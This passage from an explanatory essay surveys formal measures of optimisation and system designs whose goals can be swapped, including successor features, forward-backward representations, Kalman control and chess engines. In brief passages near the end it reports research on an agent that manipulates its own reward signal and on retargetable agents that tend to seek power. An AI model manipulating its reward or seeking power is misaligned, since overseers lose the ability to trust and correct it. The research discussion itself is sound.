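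This variant's weakness is that the score depends on the worst outcome, even one that never happens. Suppose we add an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a utility of −996. The three real outcomes are then 996, 999 and 1,000 above it, the best contributes almost exactly a third of the total, and the score nearly doubles to 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's figure. The article claims that a hugely negative imaginary outcome can instead push the score as low as we like, but its formula does not have that effect. The variant also fails in the case that motivated it. The second best of three outcomes should earn more credit when it is almost as good as the best, but it always gets 0 bits because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

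John Wentworth's proposal, which the article also reviews, turns the utilities into a probability distribution:

$$q_u(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_{x'}2^{u(x')}}$$

Each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability under q. In an efficient code built for q, doubling an outcome's probability shortens its description by one bit. Each unit of expected utility that a system gains therefore shortens the average description of the result by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as making the world easy to describe in this code. This doesn't provide a common unit for optimisation, though, because doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved.

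### Six conditions and what they imply

A follow-up in August 2023 approached the problem from the other end, by listing the properties that a good measure should have. Let p be the baseline, p_a the distribution of outcomes after an action a, and u the utility function. The score OP(p, p_a, u) should satisfy six formal conditions:

- **Continuity:** a slight change in p, p_a or u changes the score only slightly.
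- **Scaling:** multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- **Shifting:** adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change the score.
- **Zero:** an action that leaves expected utility the same as under the baseline scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity:** if one action gives a higher expected utility than another, it gets a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity:** if we choose between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely we are to choose each.

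An informal seventh condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should provide information that expected utility doesn't, and it shouldn't change drastically because of outcomes that never happen.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scaling, shifting and convex-linearity but not the other three. Continuity fails because the score jumps when two outcomes become tied. A delivery to room 734 scores 10 bits when the goal ranks that room just ahead of room 735, but 9 bits when it ranks them equally. Zero fails because a robot that picks a room at random averages about 1.4 bits when the goal ranks all 1,024 rooms, even though it does no better than the baseline. Strict monotonicity fails because the reckless robot outscores the cautious one.

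The six conditions together leave little freedom. The argument goes as follows.

1. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. For a given baseline and goal, the measure therefore assigns a number to each outcome.
2. Those numbers are themselves a utility function. By strict monotonicity, they rank all probability distributions over outcomes in the same order as u does.
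3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on utility implies that two utility functions that rank all such distributions alike can differ only in scale and zero point. The numbers are therefore a stretched and shifted copy of u.
4. By the zero condition, the baseline must score zero on average, which fixes the shift.

Only the amount of stretching remains undetermined, so every measure that satisfies the conditions has the form

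$$OP(p,p_a,u)=k(p,u)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[u]\big)$$

where k is a positive number that depends on the baseline and the goal but not on the action. The scaling condition requires k to halve when all the utilities double. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility in different units, which is hardly interesting in the sense of the seventh condition.

The follow-up calls this result moderately strong evidence that no measure will satisfy all seven conditions. It isn't a strict proof, because somebody might find a k that depends on p and u in an illuminating way. The formal conditions also need an exception for goals that assign every outcome the same utility. If we shrink a goal's utilities towards zero, the scaling condition keeps its score constant, but the continuity condition requires the score to approach zero, which is the score of a goal that assigns every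 outcome the same utility.

The choice of k determines how scores compare across goals. Two suggestions from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* fit the formula. One is the system's gain over the baseline in standard deviations, and the other is the fraction of the possible gain that it achieves. In the building with 1,024 rooms, the perfect planner gains about 32 standard deviations when its goal is room 734 but only 1 when its goal is the north side. By the other measure it scores 1 for both goals, since it achieves the whole possible gain. Both measures satisfy the formal conditions for ordinary goals, so we can't use the conditions to decide whether the planner optimised more when its goal was room 734.

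### Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as well as the action. If a robot delivers a parcel but also knocks over every plant in the corridor, knocking over the plants adds nothing to its score, because a smaller disturbance would also have delivered the parcel.

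Garrabrant's proposal can use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, to measure disturbance:

$$D(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$$

This is the average number of extra bits we need to describe outcomes that really follow p if we use a code designed for p′. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. For an action that improves on the baseline, the score is

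$$OP^{+}(p,p_a,u)=\min_{p'}\,D(p\,\|\,p')\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\ge\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]$$

If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get from p_a back to something as good as the baseline.

Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver parcels to the north side, where a parcel left to chance ends up half the time. A robot that succeeds on 90% of trips scores 0.74 bits. If we toss a coin each day to decide whether to use the robot or leave the parcel to chance, the success rate is 70%. Convex-linearity would require a score of 0.37, half of 0.74, but the score is 0.13. So although the measure can score a distribution of outcomes, that score is not an average of scores for single deliveries.

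The target's size still matters. With the same 90% success rate, the robot scores 3.3 bits when its goal is room 734. A robot that never fails scores infinity for any of the three goals, because a code designed for certain success has no description for failures, which can occur under the baseline. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would restore Yudkowsky's scores of 10, 8 and 1 for the perfect planner.

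| Measure | Formal conditions it gives up |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | Continuity, zero, strict monotonicity |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | Continuity, zero, strict monotonicity |
| Altair's relative growth | Shifting |
| Wentworth's saving in description length, relative to the baseline | Scaling |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | Convex-linearity |

### Attempts to leave the goal out

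All these measures take a goal as an input. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair instead suggests that a system is being optimised if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling, so that a shorter program can describe it. An ice cube is simpler in this sense than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of anyone's goal. Altair was still working on the mathematics. But this appears to replace the system's goal with a fixed goal of simplicity, so a machine that shuffles cards extremely well would count as doing the opposite of optimising.

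Yudkowsky gives an example of recognising optimisation without knowing its final goal. If we found alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables that carried huge currents at high temperatures, we would conclude that something had optimised them, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. We could tell because we know what makes a cable good at carrying electricity. We would therefore still be judging the cables against a goal, though one that serves many possible final goals.

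*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) likewise defines its measure relative to a utility function. For each attainable level of utility, it considers the most random behaviour that attains that level, so it doesn't assume that only excellent agents have goals. The score is how well the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts what the agent actually does. If the utility function rewards getting cheese, an agent that reliably avoids the cheese can score as highly as one that reliably gets it, because both behaviours can be predicted from the utility function. The paper acknowledges that some might prefer a negative score for the agent that avoids the cheese.

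### What the scores can compare

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two identical agents with swappable goals, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. A measure of the mechanism alone would have to give both agents the same score, so it wouldn't reflect the fact that only one succeeds. The commenter concludes that we should compare agents only when they have the same utility function.

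Suppose we compare two mechanisms using one goal and one baseline. If the goal can only be met or missed, and both mechanisms do better than the baseline, then Yudkowsky's bits, the rescaled gain in utility and Garrabrant's measure all rank them by success rate. J gives the same order, so the ranking adds no new information. When a goal has several grades of success, Yudkowsky's bits can reverse the order by expected utility, as they did for the cautious and reckless robots.

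We can also compare mechanisms across goals whose targets are the same size. If two robots have different goals, each satisfied by 4 rooms in 1,024, both can score at most 8 bits, so a difference between their scores doesn't come from the size of the target. We could also divide each score by the maximum for its goal, much like the earlier normalisation by the best achievable score. Neither method makes the goals equally difficult, since a room at the centre of a maze can be harder to reach than a room beside the loading bay, even though each is one room in 1,024.

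## Which designs let the goal be replaced without loss of competence?

For a few designs, we can prove that a system will pursue any new goal as well as any system could. The proofs assume accurate knowledge, exact planning or very simple physics. When an assumption holds only roughly, performance drops, usually more for some goals than others.

### A world model, a planner and a reward function

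One such design has three parts. A *world model* predicts what follows from each action in each situation. A *reward function* gives each situation a score. A *planner* uses the model's predictions to find the way of acting with the highest expected total score. The goal appears only in the reward function, so an engineer can replace the goal by writing a new reward function and rerunning the planner.

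If the model is right everywhere and the planning is exact, replacing the goal loses no competence. The planner always picks the best plan, so the normalised performance N(M, g) is 1 for every goal. But being right everywhere is a strong condition. If a map is right only along the routes to room 1, nobody will notice the difference from a perfect map until the goal changes.

Errors in the model affect some goals more than others, as with the two planners that each had an old map of one end of the corridor. Better planning doesn't always help. Suppose the robot's map shows a door between the storeroom and room 4 where there is really a wall. The door looks like a shortcut to room 4, and a planner that considers every route will consider this impossible one too. Limits on computing time also affect goals unevenly, because they matter more for long routes than for short ones.

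Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that shows how these losses combine. They train an agent on recorded movements without any rewards. Its model summarises each situation as a list of numbers, called *features*, and predicts the features of the next situation. For a goal g, the agent's shortfall from the best possible score is at most

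$$\frac{D_g\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L}{1-\sqrt{L/\lambda}}}\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

L is the model's training loss, λ is the weight on the part of that loss that keeps the features dissimilar, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The last term covers cases where the agent doesn't choose the action it estimates to be best. D_g measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the best behaviour for g, relative to the situations the training data cover.

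L is the same for all goals, but D_g varies. Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 1, L is 0.0001 and the last term is zero. Then the bound is about D_g times R_max. If rewards can't be negative, an agent's total reward is between 0 and 10 R_max. For a room with D_g = 2, the agent loses at most about a fifth of the maximum. If the training data hardly cover the way to another room and D_g is 20, the bound guarantees nothing, even with the same model. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it doesn't cover goals whose reward can't be written that way.

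### Estimation and control in linear systems

Control engineers have an exact result for systems with simple physics. Suppose the delivery robot should stay on the centre line of the corridor. Its sideways distance from the line is x, its steering correction is u, and its sensor reading is y:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+d_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+n_t$$

The disturbances d and the sensor errors n are independent Gaussian noise, each with variance 1. The goal is to minimize the long-run average of x² + cu², where c sets the penalty on steering.

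The best design has two parts. An estimator, the *Kalman filter*, predicts the robot's position and then moves the prediction a fraction L of the way towards the sensor reading. A controller then steers back by a fraction K of the estimated distance from the line. In the long run, these fractions are

$$L=\frac{S}{S+1}\ \text{ with }\ S^2=S+1,\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+c}\ \text{ with }\ P^2=P+c$$

When c = 1, K and L are both 0.618, because their equations are then the same. Raising c, the penalty on steering, to 4 lowers K to 0.390, so the robot corrects its position more gently. L stays at 0.618 because c doesn't appear in its equation.

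This is an instance of the *separation principle*. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the best policy estimates the state without considering the control problem, then uses the estimate as if it were the actual state. The principle holds for linear systems with any number of variables, as long as the cost is quadratic. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström give the filter's equations for continuous time, which also contain the noise levels but no costs. The same estimator can therefore be used with any quadratic cost without any loss.

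The controller does have to change with the goal. The stored goal here is the number c, and the equation for P serves as the planner, turning c into a steering rule. If an engineer raised c to 4 but left K at 0.618, the average cost would be 3.58 per step, compared with 3.18 for the correct K.

The principle depends on two facts. First, steering shifts the robot by a known amount, which the filter can allow for, so no way of steering makes the sensor readings more informative. Second, with a quadratic cost, uncertainty about the robot's position adds the same amount to the expected cost however the robot steers. The controller therefore needs only the mean of the possible positions. Gaussian noise makes this mean easy to compute, but the separation holds without it.

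With other cost functions, the controller may need more than the mean. If the only goal is to avoid touching the wall, a robot that might be anywhere within half a metre of its estimated position should keep further away than one whose estimate is accurate to a centimetre. The Kalman filter can still serve this goal because it also computes the uncertainty of its estimate, but the controller now has to use that information.

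### When actions affect what the system learns

Suppose a steering command u moves the robot by bu, where b is how strongly its wheels respond. The value of b is unknown, and the robot can estimate it only by steering. If the robot can measure its position exactly and the disturbances have a variance of 1, it can estimate b with a standard error of 0.2 from 25 commands of size 1. With 25 commands of size 0.5, the standard error is 0.4.

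A heavy penalty on steering therefore leads to small corrections, which provide less information about the robot's wheels. If somebody later gives the robot a goal that requires sharp turns, it will start with a worse estimate of b than a robot that had already been making them. The evidence behind the estimate depends on the robot's past goals, even if the rule for updating it does not.

Control theorists call this *dual control*, because each action both moves the system and gathers information. The best controller may at first steer harder than it needs to, to learn b. How much extra steering is worthwhile depends on how heavily the objective penalizes steering and how useful knowing b will be later, so a designer can't plan the learning without considering the objective. What a robot should learn when it explores a building also depends on its goal. If room 1 is its only destination,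 it has little reason to find out what is at the other end of the corridor.

### Successor features

Running a planner again for every new goal can take a long time. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to do part of the work in advance. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a system to follow a *policy* π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and then following π.

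Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features φ, such as the number of parcels and the number of letters that the robot collects. The weights w then describe the goal, and the value splits into two factors:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s,a\Big]$$

A policy's *successor features* ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature the system encounters when it follows that policy. They don't include the goal weights w, so when the weights change, multiplying ψ by the new w gives the old policy's value under the new goal.

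ψ doesn't completely separate knowledge from the goal, because it is specific to one policy. It predicts what the robot will collect if the robot keeps following that policy, which it learned for an earlier goal. Suppose the robot passes two forks on its round. At the first it can collect 6 parcels or 2 letters, and at the second it can collect 2 parcels or 6 letters. Policy A, learned when only parcels counted, collects 8 parcels, and policy B, learned when only letters counted, collects 8 letters. If parcels and letters now count equally, and we ignore discounting, each old policy is worth 8, but the best round collects 6 parcels and 6 letters and is worth 12.

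Barreto and colleagues get more out of the old policies with *generalised policy improvement*. In each situation, the system looks up the value of every action under every old policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list. At the first fork, the list looks like this:

| Action at the first fork | ψ if the robot then follows A | Value | ψ if the robot then follows B | Value |
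|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect parcels | 8 parcels, 0 letters | 8 | 6 parcels, 6 letters | 12 |
| Collect letters | 2 parcels, 2 letters | 4 | 0 parcels, 8 letters | 8 |

The robot collects the parcels, then compares again at the second fork and collects the letters, for a total of 12. Neither old policy would have done this.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best of the old ones, in any situation. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, it can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But it can still fall short of the best policy for the new goal. Suppose there is also a lift to a cupboard that holds 7 parcels and 7 letters, and emptying the cupboard leaves the robot no time for the forks. Policy A would skip the cupboard because it can collect 8 parcels elsewhere, and policy B would skip it for the same reason. If the robot took the lift, both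 old policies would bring it straight back down, so taking the lift appears to be worth only 8. The robot therefore collects 12 items instead of the 14 in the cupboard.

A second theorem limits this loss according to how much the new goal differs from the old ones. If w is the new goal and the w_j are goals for which the system has already learned the best policies, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

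where φ_max is the greatest length that the feature vector can have. Performance should therefore be good near goals that the system has already practised. Barreto and colleagues suggest building a library of policies so that every goal of interest has a practised goal nearby. The bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.9, features of length at most 1 and no errors, it is 20 times the distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10, so the bound gives no guarantee once the distance reaches 0.5.

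The method worked better than that in practice. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated space with four rooms, where an agent had to pick up good objects, avoid bad ones and reach an exit. The rewards for three classes of objects changed 250 times. On average, the agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as one that reused old policies in a simpler way. That simpler agent earned about twice as much as one with no special method for transfer. Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 targets and tested it on 8 others. Its performance on the 8 improved as it practised the 4. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the terms needed to describe the test goals.

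A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some guarantees hold even when the goal is not a weighted sum of the features. The approach is still in use. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn without rewards and receive a new w at test time. These agents can use generalised policy improvement to combine what they have learned.

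### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) presents a method that aims to avoid needing features chosen by a designer or a list of practised goals. The agent explores an environment without rewards and then accepts any reward function. It converts the reward function into a vector z of d numbers, which is its stored goal, and follows a policy π_z that it has already learned for that vector. This policy is an *amortised policy*, a learned mapping from situations to actions that replaces planning at the moment of acting.

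The method uses the *successor measure* M^π, a table of how much discounted time the agent will spend at each later situation and action. Multiplying this table by the rewards gives the value of the policy. Touati and Ollivier look for two functions, F (forward) and B (backward), whose product gives this table for every policy π_z at once. For a finite environment, the argument that this is enough goes as follows.

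1. For each z, the table for π_z is F_zᵀB, so the value of π_z under a reward r is F_zᵀBr.
2. The agent stores z = Br. The value of π_z is then F_zᵀz.
3. By definition, π_z takes the action with the highest F_zᵀz in every situation. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own values.
4. A policy with this property is optimal, by a standard theorem of reinforcement learning.

If F and B are exact, the policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. Step 3 is possible because the same vector encodes the reward and indexes the policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), versions without this link may need a computationally intensive search for the best policy once the reward is specified.

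Touati and Ollivier show that exact functions exist if d is at least the number of situations times the number of actions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that they can't exist with a smaller d. A robot with 1,000 positions and four actions would need a vector of 4,000 numbers. A reward function for this robot is also a list of 4,000 numbers, so in the exact case z only re-encodes the reward function. With a shorter vector, some different reward functions must share the same z, and the agent treats them as the same goal, however much it knows about the environment. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

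A short vector can still be enough for a limited goal set. In one of the paper's examples, the positions form a ring and the agent can step left, step right or stay. Suppose the ring has 12 rooms, placed like the hours on a clock. B represents each room by its two coordinates on the clock face, and F represents each action by the coordinates of the room it leads to. When the agent is in room 0 and its goal is room 3, a step towards room 3 scores 0.5, staying scores 0, and a step the other way scores −0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring action finds a shortest path to every room. Each vector has two numbers, whereas an exact representation would need 36.

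The same two numbers fail for goals that combine rooms. If rooms 3 and 5 are equally good, their coordinates add up to a vector that points at room 4, so the robot goes there and stays instead of going to either goal room. If rooms 3 and 9 are equally good, their coordinates cancel out and the stored vector is zero. Every action then scores the same, so the robot has no basis for choosing a move, even when it is one room away from a goal.

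Touati and Ollivier saw a similar blurring in their experiments. In a maze of four rooms, an agent using vectors of size d = 25 often stopped next to its goal. Performance rose with d, and the best agents did about as well as agents trained specifically to reach goals. With larger vectors, their agents also achieved goals involving several places, such as going to the nearer of two targets or avoiding forbidden spots on the way.

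They also bound the loss when F and B are inexact. If the average error in the successor measure is at most ε, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and no negative rewards, this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/3, or about 3% of the successor measure's total of 10. The error is measured for the policy used for the new goal, so it can vary widely between goals.

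Zheng and colleagues prove that with a shorter vector, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. These errors may do less harm than their size suggests. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies the values by 1,000, and an agent with wrong values can still choose the right actions, as the robot on the ring does for single rooms.

### Recent zero-shot results

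Researchers now call agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no further computation. *Zero-shot* means the agent gets no further training after it receives the goal. Zheng and colleagues use the word only in this sense and don't require the behaviour to be optimal, which fits the results better.

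Jajoo and colleagues compared a forward-backward agent (FB), a related method called PSM, and their own method, RLDP, which uses the features described earlier. One test environment has a point that moves in a plane and four goals, one in each corner. These are the average scores over four training runs:

| Goal | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 944 | 924 | 890 |
| Top right | 551 | 666 | 795 |
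| Bottom left | 672 | 801 | 805 |
| Bottom right | 273 | 123 | 193 |

The FB agent scores more than three times as much in one corner as in another. Some of this difference may be because the bottom right is hard to reach. But RLDP scored 795 at the top right, so FB's 551 there is at most 69% of the best possible score. FB's results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 282 at the top right and 275 at the bottom right.

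Which method scores higher also depends on the goal. For a simulated walking body, PSM beat FB on average at walking (876 to 779) and running (451 to 381), but FB was far better at flipping (977 to 621). Neither method had the higher average on every goal, even among the four that Jajoo and colleagues tested for this body.

Some of the unevenness comes from the features. Jajoo and colleagues found that when a network learns only to predict its own next features, the features of different situations slowly become more alike. The model may still predict well, but it can express fewer reward functions. Penalizing similar features raised the average score, and even a small penalty made a statistically significant difference. On six tasks where the training data covered little of the environment, RLDP beat all the other methods on five. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to RLDP learning features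 without having to predict the results of untried actions.

Zheng and colleagues study a different source of error: in a forward-backward agent, F and the policies depend on each other, so each changes while the other is learning. The usual proof that such training converges doesn't apply. They trained the agent in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct values, and its estimates were still slightly wrong after 100,000 steps. One symptom was that adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it, which leaves the goal the same, changed the agent's value estimates in ways it shouldn't have.

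The paper's simpler version, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the single policy that produced the training data, then improves on that policy once for whatever goal is given. In the small environment, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller than FB's, though its target was easier. It scored higher than FB in eight of ten benchmark domains. The average score rose from 246 to 645 for a four-legged body but fell from 400 to 379 for the walking body. The average improvement is given as 24% in the abstract but as 1.4 times in the results section, and averaging the ratios in the results table supports the larger figure.

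Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single improvement isn't always enough. In the cupboard example, one round of improvement won't send the robot up in the lift if every policy whose value it has learned would come straight back down. One-step FB also did badly at moving a single cube to a target, scoring 3 compared with 30 for a method that learns distances between situations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such goals are hard for it because the reward is zero nearly everywhere, so the stored vector depends on a single situation.

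Larger systems limit the range of goals in other ways. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a forward-backward model to control a humanoid robot, which can then imitate a movement or pursue a reward without retraining. Training favours behaviour that resembles recordings of human motion. This should help with goals that people usually achieve through ordinary movement, but presumably less with a goal such as rolling along the corridor.

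### Goals that the world model cannot express

All these designs need the new goal expressed in terms the system can use, and those terms may cover less than the system has learned. Touati and Ollivier trained an agent for the video game Ms. Pacman using a B that represents only the character's position. The agent can then pursue any reward that depends on position. It has also learned to avoid monsters, because otherwise it wouldn't reach most places, but nobody can give it the goal of being near a monster because B doesn't represent monsters.

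The terms in which an agent models the world can also change while its goal stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one. An agent with a classical model of physics might have a goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined as a condition on the movement of atoms. If its new model is a quantum one with no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. Even if the planner and the new model are both excellent, the agent can't evaluate any plan until somebody translates the goal into the new model's terms.

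De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals and tests it on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a way of matching each new cell to the old ones, and each old cell to the new ones, so that each model predicts the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The new right end matches the old right end almost perfectly, so the goal carries over intact.

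Other goals don't carry over so well. The program matches the new middle cell to the old second cell with a weight of 0.503 and to the old third cell with a weight of 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the translated goal would assign full value to the new second cell and about half to the middle one. The goal would become vaguer even though the agent's map had become more accurate. The ends avoid this problem because the agent can identify them with its sensors in both models.

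An agent whose goal is about what it perceives, such as AIXI's reward signal, doesn't need that goal translated when its model changes, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate the signal, much as a forged diamond could fool a camera that counts diamonds.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the related difficulty of getting a goal from a person's model of the world into a machine's. People care about things they don't observe directly. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what somebody wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. The person may rank that world level with a similar one without the genocide, though they would strongly prefer the second if they knew about it. The system could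 model the genocide accurately and still store a goal that ignores it. To store the right goal, it would have to find the part of its own model that corresponds to what the person cares about, and there may be no neat match.

Engineers face the same difficulty with a delivery robot that has learned its own model from camera images. The robot might navigate better than one with a floor plan, but engineers would have to find out how its model represents room 3 before they could store that room as the goal.

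### Retargetability without skill

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a formal definition of retargetability that is much weaker than the properties of these designs. It applies to decision procedures with an adjustable setting. Roughly, such a procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if some fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

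One of its example procedures chooses A when the setting is 1 and B when it is 2 through 6. Swapping 1 with 2 redirects the procedure from A to B, so it is retargetable, although the numbers don't describe any goal. Procedures that choose the outcome with the highest utility, or choose at random, also qualify. A "stubborn" procedure, which always chooses A, does not qualify. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers decision-making ranging from optimal to random.

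The definition is this broad because the paper uses it to study which outcomes are common across settings. In the example with six numbers, five lead to B. More generally, under most settings, retargetable procedures tend to produce an outcome from the larger of two sets. The paper applies this to power, since an agent that stays alive usually keeps more outcomes available than one that doesn't.

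This kind of retargetability concerns which outcomes occur, so a system can have it without being good at reaching its stored goal. Suppose a faulty delivery robot always goes to the room numbered one higher than the number in its destination cell, or to room 1 when the cell contains a 4. Changing the number changes where the robot goes, so we can retarget it from any room to any other. But it never delivers a parcel to the right room, so its performance J is as low as possible for all four goals.

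## How much competence does a replaceable goal cost?

A planner that can take a parcel to any room needs a map of the whole building and has to work out a route to each new destination. A robot that only serves room 1 needs neither the map nor the route planning. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that, in general, a system whose goal can be freely exchanged is less efficient at any one goal than a specialised system could be.

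Millidge's argument is about orthogonality "at runtime", his term for replaceability. The orthogonality thesis is about orthogonality "in design", so his argument doesn't count against it. When readers objected to his term, he suggested "well factoredness" instead.

His standard of comparison is a design with a separate world model, planner and reward function. Such a system has to learn and store facts that are irrelevant to its present goal, because another goal might require them. It also can't build in shortcuts that work for only one goal. Agents that learn to act directly from rewards, like the early deep Q-learning systems, are at the other extreme. If a robot of this kind earns rewards only at room 1, its training doesn't make it remember what the door of room 4 looks like, and it can't recover that information when the goal changes.

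Millidge calls the trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem covers only search algorithms that can't read their goals. His argument is stronger without the theorem, because the drawbacks he lists are real. He doesn't estimate their size, and says the important unknown is how steeply efficiency falls as a system becomes more general.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

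Much of the possible saving in computation comes from not planning afresh each time. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls a system a *direct* optimiser if it computes a response to each situation as it arises, for example by searching through possible moves. An *amortised* optimiser has instead learned a function from many solved cases and applies it once to get each response. It is called amortised because the work of learning is spread over all the later uses.

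Suppose a robot takes 2 seconds to plan a trip, or 0.01 seconds with a learned policy that takes 100 hours of computing to train. The policy saves 1.99 seconds per trip, so it makes up for its training time after about 181,000 trips. If the goal changes every 1,000 trips and each change requires new training, the policy never saves as much time as its training takes.

The two kinds of system also need different inputs. Millidge notes that a chess program based on search needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. In unfamiliar positions, the search program can still calculate, but the amortised player depends on how well its learned function generalises.

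Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves to its search and a learned value function to judge positions without playing them out. Learning can replace a lot of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, beat the chess engine Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. But AlphaZero learned which positions tend to lead to a win, so the knowledge that makes its search efficient is specific to that goal. Millidge adds that people are hybrids too, acting mostly from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important.

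### A chess engine with a new goal

Chess is a useful test because the rules are a perfect world model, and they stay the same when the goal changes. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes redirecting the search process inside a trained network, and one commenter imagines giving Stockfish the goal of maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. A player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, so that goal is already achieved on the first move. Suppose instead that the goal is to have as many pawns as possible left after 40 moves.

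Like the pawn-promoting program, the engine keeps its rules and its search but no longer has a suitable evaluation function. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes two evaluation functions. The classical one combines chess concepts that experts chose by hand, and the newer one, NNUE, is a neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions. Both would give a very high score to a position in which White can force checkmate by giving up three pawns, even though that position is bad for keeping pawns. The engine's endgame tables, which list the results of best play when few pieces remain, are also useless until somebody recomputes them for the new goal.

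The commenter expects such losses to be severe, because specialised heuristics multiply a program's speed, and compares sorting a list by random shuffling with quicksort, a standard sorting method. For ten items, random shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort takes about 24 comparisons. But quicksort is also retargetable. It sorts parcels by weight as quickly as by address, because the rule for comparing two items is an input. Quicksort relies on something that all orderings have in common, so the example shows that a method can be specialised to a domain without being specialised to one goal.

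### Playing strength after a change of rules

Measurements from game-playing programs give some idea of the loss in competence. Most use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

Fairy-Stockfish is a version of Stockfish that plays many chess variants. According to its *Playing strength*, it is rated about 3800 in shogi (Japanese chess) with a neural network trained for that game, and about 2700 with a handcrafted evaluation. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that the handcrafted version would score about one point in 560 games against the neural network version. The gap is much smaller in ordinary chess. Stockfish's developers put it at more than 80 rating points in 2020, and *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post quoting the engine's documentation, gives about 250 for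 the handcrafted evaluation they removed in 2023.

A rating of 2700 in shogi is still between a top amateur and a professional. The developers also say that the engine usually plays at master level in variants that users have just invented, with no adaptation. The engine keeps a lot of competence without a trained evaluation, though the strength estimates are the developers' own, and some rest on few games.

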